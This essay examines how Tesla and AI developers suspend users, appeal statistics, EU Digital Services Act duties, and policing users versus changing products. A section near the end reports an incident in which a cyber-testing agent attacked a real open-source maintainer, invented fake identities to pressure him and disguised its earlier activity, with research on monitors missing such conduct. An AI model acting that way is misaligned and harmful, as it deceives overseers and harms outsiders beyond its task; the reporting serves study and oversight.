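When a developer removes someone by mistake, that person can lose a feature they paid for, years of saved work or a tool they need for their job. A fair developer would publish its rules before enforcing them, and would tell anyone it removed what they did, when, and which rule they broke. The penalty would fit the seriousness of the breach and the strength of the evidence. If the person objected, someone who had not made the original decision would review it. If the decision was wrong, the developer would give back everything the person had lost.

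### An owner who had paid $6,000

Arthur Frederick Hasler, a retired NASA scientist, described losing FSD Beta in 2022 in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Full Self Driving Beta*. He had paid $6,000 for the "Full Self-Driving" option in October 2019, about two years before Tesla let him download the beta. He and his wife used it for 206 days. The car reached Tesla's limit of five strikes after he had three forced disengagements and his wife had two on one rural trip in Wisconsin.

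Hasler knew about the limit, but Tesla did not tell him when each forced disengagement had occurred or why, so he had to guess what caused them. In a message in the car, Tesla attributed the suspension to "recent driving behavior" and promised to restore access with an upcoming software release, but gave no date.

Hasler insisted that he had been watching the road and had only failed to put the right force on the wheel. He added that a driver has to look away from the road to see the silent warning on the touchscreen. His account isn't enough to establish whether he was attentive, but FSD Beta was also monitoring him with a camera, and a reviewer could have checked that data if Tesla had kept it. Hasler saw no way to ask for a review and wrote that there was nothing he could do.

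The suspension also removed a safeguard. Tesla had suspended Hasler from FSD Beta for inattention, which left him with ordinary Autosteer. He wrote that with Autosteer he could look at the car's screen or his phone for more than about 15 seconds without a warning, which FSD Beta had not allowed.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Every six months, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed.

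| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The 10.6% overturn rate covers only bans that users appealed, so it is not the error rate for all bans. About 11 million bans in the first half of 2026 were not appealed, and these figures do not show how many of them were justified.

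Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 0.37% of the total. If the people who did not appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, because an innocent person has more reason to appeal than a spammer. But the share of bans that were mistaken is probably higher than 0.37%, since some innocent people give up and reviewers can reject a good appeal.

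Automated accounts make the figures even harder to interpret. A spammer can open thousands of accounts with a script and abandon them once they are banned. If 10 million of the 11.4 million accounts were automated, the other 1.4 million would have belonged to ordinary users, of whom 28% appealed and 3% got their accounts back. The risk to an ordinary user would have been at least one in 33.

The totals also cover all of Anthropic's users and several kinds of breach, so they do not show how often it wrongly expels people from early-access programs. The range of offences may have widened too. Anthropic described its bans in 2024 and the first half of 2025 as enforcement of its usage policy, but its report for the second half of 2025 added its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Someone banned for seeming to be in an unsupported country may be able to clear themselves with proof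 of address, but proving that a request for malicious code had an innocent purpose is much harder.

Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans and the appeals against them both rose nearly eightfold, but overturned bans rose 25-fold. Anthropic may have become less careful about whom it banned, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. A company that rejected every appeal would have an overturn rate of zero, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that few bans were mistaken.

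Online platforms vary widely in how often they overturn their decisions on appeal. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blogger's analysis of filings under European law, found that very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN. Many of these complaints concerned posts or product listings rather than accounts, so the figures are a poor benchmark for Anthropic, but they suggest that overturn rates depend heavily on what a company removes and who complains.

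Anthropic could afford to hire people to read the appeals, but not to check every ban. At ten minutes per case, reading the 398,000 appeals would have taken about 75 full-time staff over the half-year, while checking all 11.4 million bans would have taken about 2,100.

### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI suspended some users' accounts by mistake. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces the company's status log. OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 p.m. and acknowledged the incorrect suspensions at 3:19 p.m. By 7:09 p.m. it said it had restored access, but two hours later it was still finding more affected users. It closed the incident the next morning, nearly 17 hours after it began investigating. By then it had emailed the affected users about their accounts and, where relevant, their subscriptions. The log does not include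 the number of users affected.

OpenAI's support staff later gave the date as 5 July in a forum reply, almost certainly by mistake. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a separate copy of the log, also dates the event to 5 June. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) describes a different fault, which affected subscriptions on 25 June.

The July date appears in a reply to *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026), a complaint about being caught up in the mass suspension. Madbaron had appealed immediately and received what looked like an automatic rejection, while people who waited reportedly got their accounts back. Support answered that this account had been banned a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it manually. Madbaron remembered being banned on a Thursday, and 4 June was a Thursday, so Support may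 well be right about the timing, though that doesn't establish whether the ban was justified.

Support also told Madbaron that it could not override a final appeal decision or start a second review, and acknowledged that this was frustrating for people whose appeals came "before a broader fix was in place". Under such a rule, an innocent person who appeals promptly can be worse off than one who waits. A developer that finds a fault in its suspensions should therefore reopen the appeals it rejected while the fault lasted, without waiting for users to ask.

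In *Account Deactivated*, another user, rvarella, reported receiving a ban email on 5 June and an automated rejection of their appeal. Support first suggested appealing again, which rvarella said the system would not allow. It then said the appropriate team had reviewed the account, the outcome stood and it could give no more information about the decision. rvarella wrote that they did not understand the accusation, which made it hard to answer. The matching date does not prove that this ban was one of the mistakes.

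Rvarella also wanted to recover years of work. Support pointed to OpenAI's Privacy Portal, where people can request copies of their data. According to *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026), OpenAI's help centre does not say whether the portal works for deactivated accounts, and someone who cannot log in cannot use the ordinary export function. A developer has little reason to withhold a person's notes just because it no longer wants them as a customer, though it would have to withhold material that is itself dangerous or illegal, such as stolen records.

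Another wave of complaints began on 7 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described the reports as unverified. One came from a subscriber to the $200-a-month Pro plan who reportedly also belonged to OpenAI's access program for cybersecurity specialists and logged in with a physical security key. The user suspected that connecting through servers in several countries had triggered the ban. If the report is accurate, passing the program's checks did not protect this person from ordinary account enforcement.

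Some of these users doubted that anyone had read their appeals. One said that OpenAI had rejected a detailed appeal in about a minute. Another, whose account OpenAI said was linked to a previously banned one, reported a rejection after about an hour. Sina reported in *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) that OpenAI's support account did not explain the bans and directed people to the appeal form. It also reported that OpenAI had begun limiting the number of paid accounts per device a few days earlier. If that limit caused some of the bans, people may have had only days to learn about the rule before losing their accounts.

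A successful appeal may not restore everything a user had. After a similar wave in late June, one user said OpenAI had restored their account with an apology but moved it from a paid plan to the free one.

### What European law requires

A removed user's rights usually depend first on the terms of service, which the developer writes. OpenAI's 2024 terms for safety researchers allowed it to withdraw features without notice. A user who thinks a developer has broken its own terms can sue, but few would do that over a subscription of $20 or $200 a month.

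The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) adds duties that a company cannot remove through its terms, and these duties depend on the type of service. An intermediary service carries or stores information for its users. A hosting service stores information that users provide, and an online platform also makes that information available to the public. The table lists the main duties in the text published by the Council of the EU.

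| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Explain restrictions and complaint procedures in the terms, and enforce the restrictions proportionately | All intermediary services |
| Report every year on complaints, reversals and the accuracy of automated tools | Intermediary services, except most small companies |
| Give a specific reason for a suspension no later than the day it starts | Hosting services |
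| Accept free complaints for at least six months, and not decide them by software alone | Online platforms, except most small companies |
| Take part in outside dispute settlement | Online platforms, except most small companies |

A statement of reasons must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the result. This would have addressed many of the complaints above. But the duty to provide a statement applies only when the company objects to information that the user provided. A prompt asking for malware might count, but a login from an unsupported country or a failed identity check probably would not. The duty also excludes deceptive commercial spam.

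The rights to complain and to take a dispute outside the company are narrower still, because most chatbot conversations are private and so do not look like content on an online platform. Someone who publishes a customised chatbot has a better claim. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and its catalogue of such chatbots, and says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the Act's complaint procedure. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act.

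The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, but this does not itself give banned users a right to appeal, because the Digital Services Act's complaint procedure applies to online platforms, not search engines. The Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that answers users' queries partly by searching the web (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet additional duties, such as assessing the risks its service poses to fundamental rights and public security (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

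It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI's user count in *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* includes only people who use the search features. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put that count at 159.1 million and say it is only part of ChatGPT's users in the EU. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess the risks of the chat function too, as a system related to search, and note that vetted researchers will be able to request data about such risks. Researchers might be able to study wrongful suspensions this way if they can show that the suspensions pose a wide enough risk to users' rights.

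These DSA rules fit early-access programs poorly. FSD Beta steers a car, so Tesla is not acting as an intermediary service when it switches the software off. A company that sends private requests to Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber is not publishing anything. Developers could still adopt the procedures voluntarily.

### Why outside review needs evidence

An outside reviewer can do little without the material that led to the ban. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes about six social media platforms but not AI services, documents this problem in its *Transparency Report*. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions and could accept over 5,000 of them. The platforms usually did not supply the relevant content, so the centre had seen the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 cases. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those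 cases.

When a platform sends it nothing about a dispute, Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default. This helps explain why outside bodies ruled against platforms in 85.5% of disputes in the blogger's analysis. Across all types of dispute, 72% of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions were defaults, and when it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Its decisions aren't binding, so a user who wins by default may not get their account back.

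AI developers would have a similar problem if they deleted the conversations behind a ban. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but the DSA gives users of online platforms six months to complain. A developer that wants to allow outside review would have to keep the disputed material from the time it suspends someone until the appeal period ends.

### What an explanation gives away

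Developers have a serious argument for telling removed users little about the reasons. An attacker who learns how they were detected can avoid it next time and tell others. An explanation can also warn a suspect that the police are interested, or expose the person who reported them.

An explanation can reveal which rule the user allegedly broke, what they allegedly did, the evidence for it, or how the developer detected it. An innocent person mostly needs the first two. A security consultant accused of attacking a particular company's server on 3 June can produce the contract that authorised the test. An intruder given the same explanation learns little except that the developer noticed the attack, which the suspension had already made fairly obvious. Knowing the method of detection would help the intruder much more, and an innocent person rarely needs it for a defence.

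Keeping the reason for a ban secret is more useful when it is harder for the expelled user to open new accounts and experiment. Suppose an expelled attacker has a list of 16 things that might have caused the ban, such as a payment card or a phrase in the prompts, and exactly one of them did. The attacker can find the cause with four new accounts by changing half of the remaining possibilities on each one and waiting to see whether the developer bans it. If an account requires only an email address, secrecy gains the developer very little. It helps more in a program that checks government IDs, because the attacker would need four more identities.

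Tesla has almost no reason to withhold the details of a driver's strikes. The system gives audible warnings before it forces a disengagement, so a driver already knows roughly what it detects. Giving Hasler the dates and times of his strikes would have helped him avoid more of them without helping anyone defeat the sensor.

Some cases justify withholding even the conduct that led to removal, at least for a while. If a developer has reported a suspected bomb-maker to the police, an explanation could prompt that person to destroy evidence or act sooner. An independent reviewer could see the full file while the user receives only the general rule. The user could not respond to the evidence, but someone other than the developer would have checked it.

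### Suspending first and deciding later

Developers also have good reason to cut off access before hearing from the user. One of the intrusions that Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters took about three hours, so a developer that gave notice and waited a day for a reply could have let the attackers finish. In a case involving a weapon, the same delay could lead to deaths. These risks justify suspending access at once, but the removal should not become permanent until someone has reviewed it.

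Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flagged account belongs to an intruder who will cause $1 million of damage unless the developer suspends it. Suspending the account prevents an expected $10,000 of damage. If the account belongs to an innocent consultant, each day without access costs them $1,500. A two-day suspension therefore has an expected cost of $2,970, so it is worthwhile even though 99% of the people suspended are innocent. The expected cost exceeds the expected benefit if the review takes more than about a week, and the average case at Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days.

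Weak evidence can therefore support an interim suspension, provided the review is quick. The DSA uses this procedure for trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority. When the authorities have legitimate reasons to investigate a flagger, they suspend its status during the investigation, which they must finish without undue delay. They revoke the status only if the investigation confirms the problem. They must also let a dispute-settlement body respond to their findings before they withdraw its certification.

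A trusted-access program could apply the same steps. The developer could first withdraw only the riskiest capabilities, such as writing exploits, and leave the participant with the ordinary model. It could then contact the participant through an address or telephone number confirmed at admission. This would often reveal a stolen password, because the real owner would know nothing about the suspicious requests. A second person would decide whether to restore access or expel the participant. If the developer confirmed a mistake, it would give a full refund and return any stored work.

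This would be expensive for a service with hundreds of millions of accounts, and easy appeals attract abuse. YouTube, for example, issued about 1.5 million suspensions in half a year to people who repeatedly filed plainly unfounded complaints. Both problems are smaller for a program with a few hundred organisations, because it receives fewer appeals and its participants have already proved who they are.

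The argument for acting quickly is weakest for FSD Beta's strikes. The car disengages the software during the trip, so the immediate danger from misuse has passed before Tesla decides on a longer suspension. Tesla has time to tell the owner what happened and consider their reply.

### The figures that trusted-access programs do not publish

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes figures for its trusted-access programs in its general transparency reporting, so readers cannot find out how many applicants the companies refuse, how many participants they remove, or how many appeal and win. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government requests and child safety reports, but none for bans, appeals or overturned bans.

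OpenAI's European filings cover complaints, but only for services and users within the Act's scope. OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions in those filings, and one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. The number of suspensions therefore can't be treated as the number of people who lost access.

The missing figures matter most where a developer admits a mistake, as OpenAI did with the technical fault that removed some users from Daybreak Blue. The fault might be an isolated failure if it affected 20 people, but if it affected 2,000 and most could not return, the identity check would be keeping out many of the defenders it was meant to admit.

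Yearly totals would reveal little to attackers. A developer could publish the number of applications, refusals, suspensions and expulsions, the broad reasons for them, the number of appeals and overturned decisions, and the median time to a decision. The NIH went much further when it described every recorded violation. Yearly totals are usually less likely to identify a participant than detailed descriptions, which might do so in a program with a few hundred organisations.

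## Policing users compared with changing the product

Tesla requires drivers to supervise FSD and suspends those who repeatedly fail to. Tesla also decides how the software behaves, which roads it works on and how long a driver can look away before a warning sounds. Critics object that a company can penalize drivers to pass off a flaw in its own design as their misconduct. US regulators and a Florida jury have examined that objection in detail.

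### What regulators asked Tesla to change

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, it recommended that Tesla and other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether the driver was engaged. In September 2021, when Tesla was about to give more drivers access to FSD Beta, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told the Wall Street Journal that the company should first deal with basic safety issues. The next month she wrote to Musk that, because of the crashes her agency had investigated, the system's design needed to change to prevent misuse.

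The Safety Score did not address that criticism. It kept out some bad drivers, but it did not limit where the drivers it admitted could use the software or make the car better at detecting inattention. Tesla widened the program anyway and dropped the score 14 months later.

NHTSA has more power, because it can order a recall. The FSD Beta recall of February 2023 concerned how the software drove. Among other faults, a car could go straight from a turn-only lane or enter a junction without stopping fully at the stop sign. Tesla corrected this with a software update and did not ask drivers to do anything new.

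In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Its update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from highways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA had treated weak policing of users as a defect in the car, and the repair included stricter policing. Policing users and changing the product overlap in driver assistance because an attention check is both part of the product and a way to police the driver.

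NHTSA soon doubted that the repair had worked. In spring 2024 it opened an inquiry, citing crashes in repaired cars and its own preliminary tests, and demanded extensive data from Tesla under threat of fines of up to $135 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla is finally going to release everything we want to know*. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the repair and could easily reverse it. Drivers who most need a safeguard are probably the most likely to switch it off.

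Two further investigations concern FSD itself. The first examines how it performs in glare, fog and other conditions that reduce visibility. After counting nine crashes, one of them fatal, NHTSA has upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before the agency seeks a recall. The second, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and turning into oncoming lanes. Electrek reported in March 2026 that the second investigation covered 58 incidents, and that NHTSA was separately examining how Tesla reports crashes.

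| Start | Action | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | NTSB criticism of the wider FSD Beta release | Not binding, and Tesla went ahead |
| February 2023 | FSD Beta recall | Tesla issued the update in 2023 |
| December 2023 | Autopilot recall over driver monitoring | Tesla issued the update, but NHTSA questioned whether it was enough |
| April 2024 | Inquiry into that update | Apparently no announced result |
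| October 2024 | Investigation of FSD in poor visibility | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| October 2025 | Investigation of FSD traffic violations | Apparently still open; NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 for part of its answers |

The alleged violations in the 2025 investigation again include driving straight from a turn-only lane, more than two years after the recall meant to correct it. Tesla has rewritten much of the software since then, so this may be a new fault with the same symptom. Either way, suspending inattentive drivers would not improve how the software recognizes lane markings.

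### Errors that no driver could catch

Tesla can reply that a supervising driver is supposed to correct such mistakes, but this defense holds only if the driver has time. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately in each crash in the traffic-violation investigation. It also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including what the car had displayed about its planned actions and whether the software had classed the driver as attentive. The agency had received 62 complaints by then.

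The answers matter because they determine how much policing drivers can achieve. Let E be the number of dangerous errors the software makes per million miles, u the share that come too suddenly for anyone to correct, and m the share of the remaining errors that drivers miss. If every uncorrected error causes a crash:

Crashes per million miles = E × (u + (1 − u) × m)

Policing drivers can reduce only m, the share of correctable errors that drivers miss. Two hypothetical systems each make ten dangerous errors per million miles. With system A, 1% of these errors are uncorrectable and drivers miss 4% of the rest. With system B, 4% are uncorrectable and drivers miss 1% of the rest.

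| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles now | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| If every driver were fully attentive | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| If the software made half as many errors | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Perfect policing would prevent four fifths of system A's crashes but only a fifth of system B's. Nobody could tell the two systems apart by counting crashes or strikes. Tesla has the logs and video needed to make that distinction, so NHTSA's request is a better test of the objection than any crash total Tesla has published.

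Improving the software alone may also reduce crashes less than expected, because drivers tend to pay less attention as errors become rarer. If system A made half as many errors but its drivers then missed 8% of the correctable ones, it would still have 0.45 crashes per million miles.

### How a jury divided the blame

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo.

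Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025 a jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

Tesla blames driver error, not its design, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. It says McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on roads it was not designed for and had not done enough to keep drivers attentive. The NTSB had raised both issues in 2017, two years before the crash.

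A strike system would have been a poor defence against this crash. On the 2020 Model 3s that Mueller and colleagues studied, the silent stage of the warnings lasted about 15 seconds, which is longer than it takes to look for a phone and enough for a car at 62 mph to travel about 420 metres. Strikes might have ended McGee's access to Autopilot earlier if he had a record of such lapses, but many drivers have one bad lapse without a long record. Limiting Autopilot to roads without cross traffic could have prevented the crash if McGee would have left the phone alone when he had to steer himself. He has said that he trusted the car to warn him and to brake.

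The jurors did not think the driver's obvious negligence excused the manufacturer. Their percentages are shares of legal blame, so they don't show that better drivers would prevent two thirds of such crashes. Either party, acting alone, might have prevented this one.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The punitive damages would then be about $128 million. A business coalition argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026),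 which lists the appeal as pending. If the court agrees with the coalition, carmakers will have less legal reason to monitor drivers better than their competitors do.

### When the user intends the harm

The objection is much weaker when a product does what a malicious user wants. If a model writes a working exploit for a thief, the model has not malfunctioned. The developer could make the model refuse all such requests, but security testers would also lose the tool.

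Trusted-access programs are meant to avoid that loss. OpenAI, for example, relies on vetting to keep criminals away from GPT-5.6-Cyber, which seldom refuses requests for help with attacks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic also gave its invited partners Mythos 5 without the safety classifiers it built into Fable 5. Both companies changed the product for everyone else and policed the few users who got the less restricted version.

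Product changes can sometimes address even deliberate rule-breaking without policing users. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel is trying to defeat the attention check, and a good camera can prevent much of this with little inconvenience to honest drivers. Product changes are harder to justify when honest and dishonest users want the same output, as they often do in security work.

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot could not rely on policing users, because it planned to let people download its model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, so a user expelled from its own service can run the same model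 elsewhere.

The cut in the model's hacking ability applies to every user, including people who would never have applied for vetting or would have lied to get through it. It also applies to every defender. The cut was small, probably because a model that is good at programming has most of the skills that hacking requires.

People may also be able to reverse the effect of leaving dangerous data out of training. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published work on open-weight protein models whose developers had done this. AISI found the safeguard effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, which is further training by someone who has the weights. People may be able to train hacking skills into a model the same way, since attack code is easy to find.

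Kimi's size gives some protection against misuse for now. Moonshot says the model is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would need 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so most people will have to use a company that hosts the model. That company could monitor its customers and ban them. But nobody can make all the hosts apply the same rules, and a well-funded gang can rent the hardware.

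### An approved tester and a model that attacked

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated network. It was an authorised tester with the developers' permission to switch off the filters that block cyberattacks, and it had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the 122 runs, which covered seven models. Agents running Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of that model's 43 runs, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

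In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

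No admission screen would have prevented this, because AISI is about as trustworthy as an applicant can be and nobody there asked for the attack. Expelling AISI would have removed the organisation that found the problem without changing the model.

AISI did make mistakes. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs used a faulty prompt that implied the task had no legitimate solution. But the model also took unsanctioned actions in runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Developers could make such precautions a condition of access. This would be a useful form of policing, though it would concern participants' equipment more than their character.

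Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) tested whether a clearer warning would have helped by recreating the incident without internet access. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue.

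With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. A participant who questioned the model to check its understanding could therefore get the right answers and still have an agent that attacked strangers.

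The behaviour also appeared in 100 other simulated security challenges, where Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or fewer. Three of those four are later Anthropic models, including Mythos 5.1 at 0.3%, which suggests that changing the model worked. But the later models also recognised much more often that they were being tested on whether they act as intended, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, but because its reasoning in 89% of runs included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

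Monitoring may miss such attacks as well. Mythos 5 often justified its actions with bad arguments that the target was part of the exercise. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident at the company, because the model's reasoning made its conduct look legitimate.

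Anthropic studied the AISI runs independently, and its report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That wording places the fault in the model rather than the customer. An outside partner's mistake played a larger part in the four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic says the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet.

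### The pause on general release

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that Anthropic would pause general release until it had improved its misuse filters, which are part of the product. In effect, the company conceded that bans are not enough when anyone can sign up for a very capable model.

Better misuse filters might not have helped AISI, which had switched them off for its test. The same applies to approved defenders if they receive a model without the usual classifiers. Amodei also delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is aimed more directly at harmful acts by the model, but it is too early to know whether six weeks will make much difference.

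### Which approach suits which harm

One way to choose between the approaches is to ask whether a harm would still occur if the user were perfectly careful and honest. If it would, the developer has to change the product or the conditions in which it runs. Otherwise, policing users might prevent it.

| Harm | What policing users can do | What changing the product can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Deter long or repeated lapses, but rarely catch a single short one | Detect lapses sooner and limit the system to roads it can handle |
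| Deliberate misuse | Keep out or remove attackers while legitimate users keep the capability, if the developer hosts the model | Reduce the capability for everyone, including people who download the model |
| Product faults | Get attentive users to catch the errors that leave them time | Remove the fault |
| Harmful acts by the model | Require participants to isolate and monitor it | Train the model to stay within its task, and build in limits on what it can reach |

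Inattention is the hardest problem to attribute to either the driver or the product. A perfect driver would never stop paying attention, but manufacturers know they won't get perfect drivers. The number of people who break a rule is a useful clue to the cause. If one driver in 1,000 stops watching the road, that driver may be the problem. But nearly half of the drivers in Nordhoff and colleagues' interviews described growing complacent with Autopilot, which makes the design a likelier cause and suspending them all a poor remedy.

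Companies also have a financial reason to prefer policing users. Suspending a driver from Autosteer for a week costs Tesla almost nothing, whereas restricting the feature to highways would make the car less attractive to every buyer. When a developer blames its users for a common failure, a regulator should therefore ask for evidence that a careful user could have prevented it.
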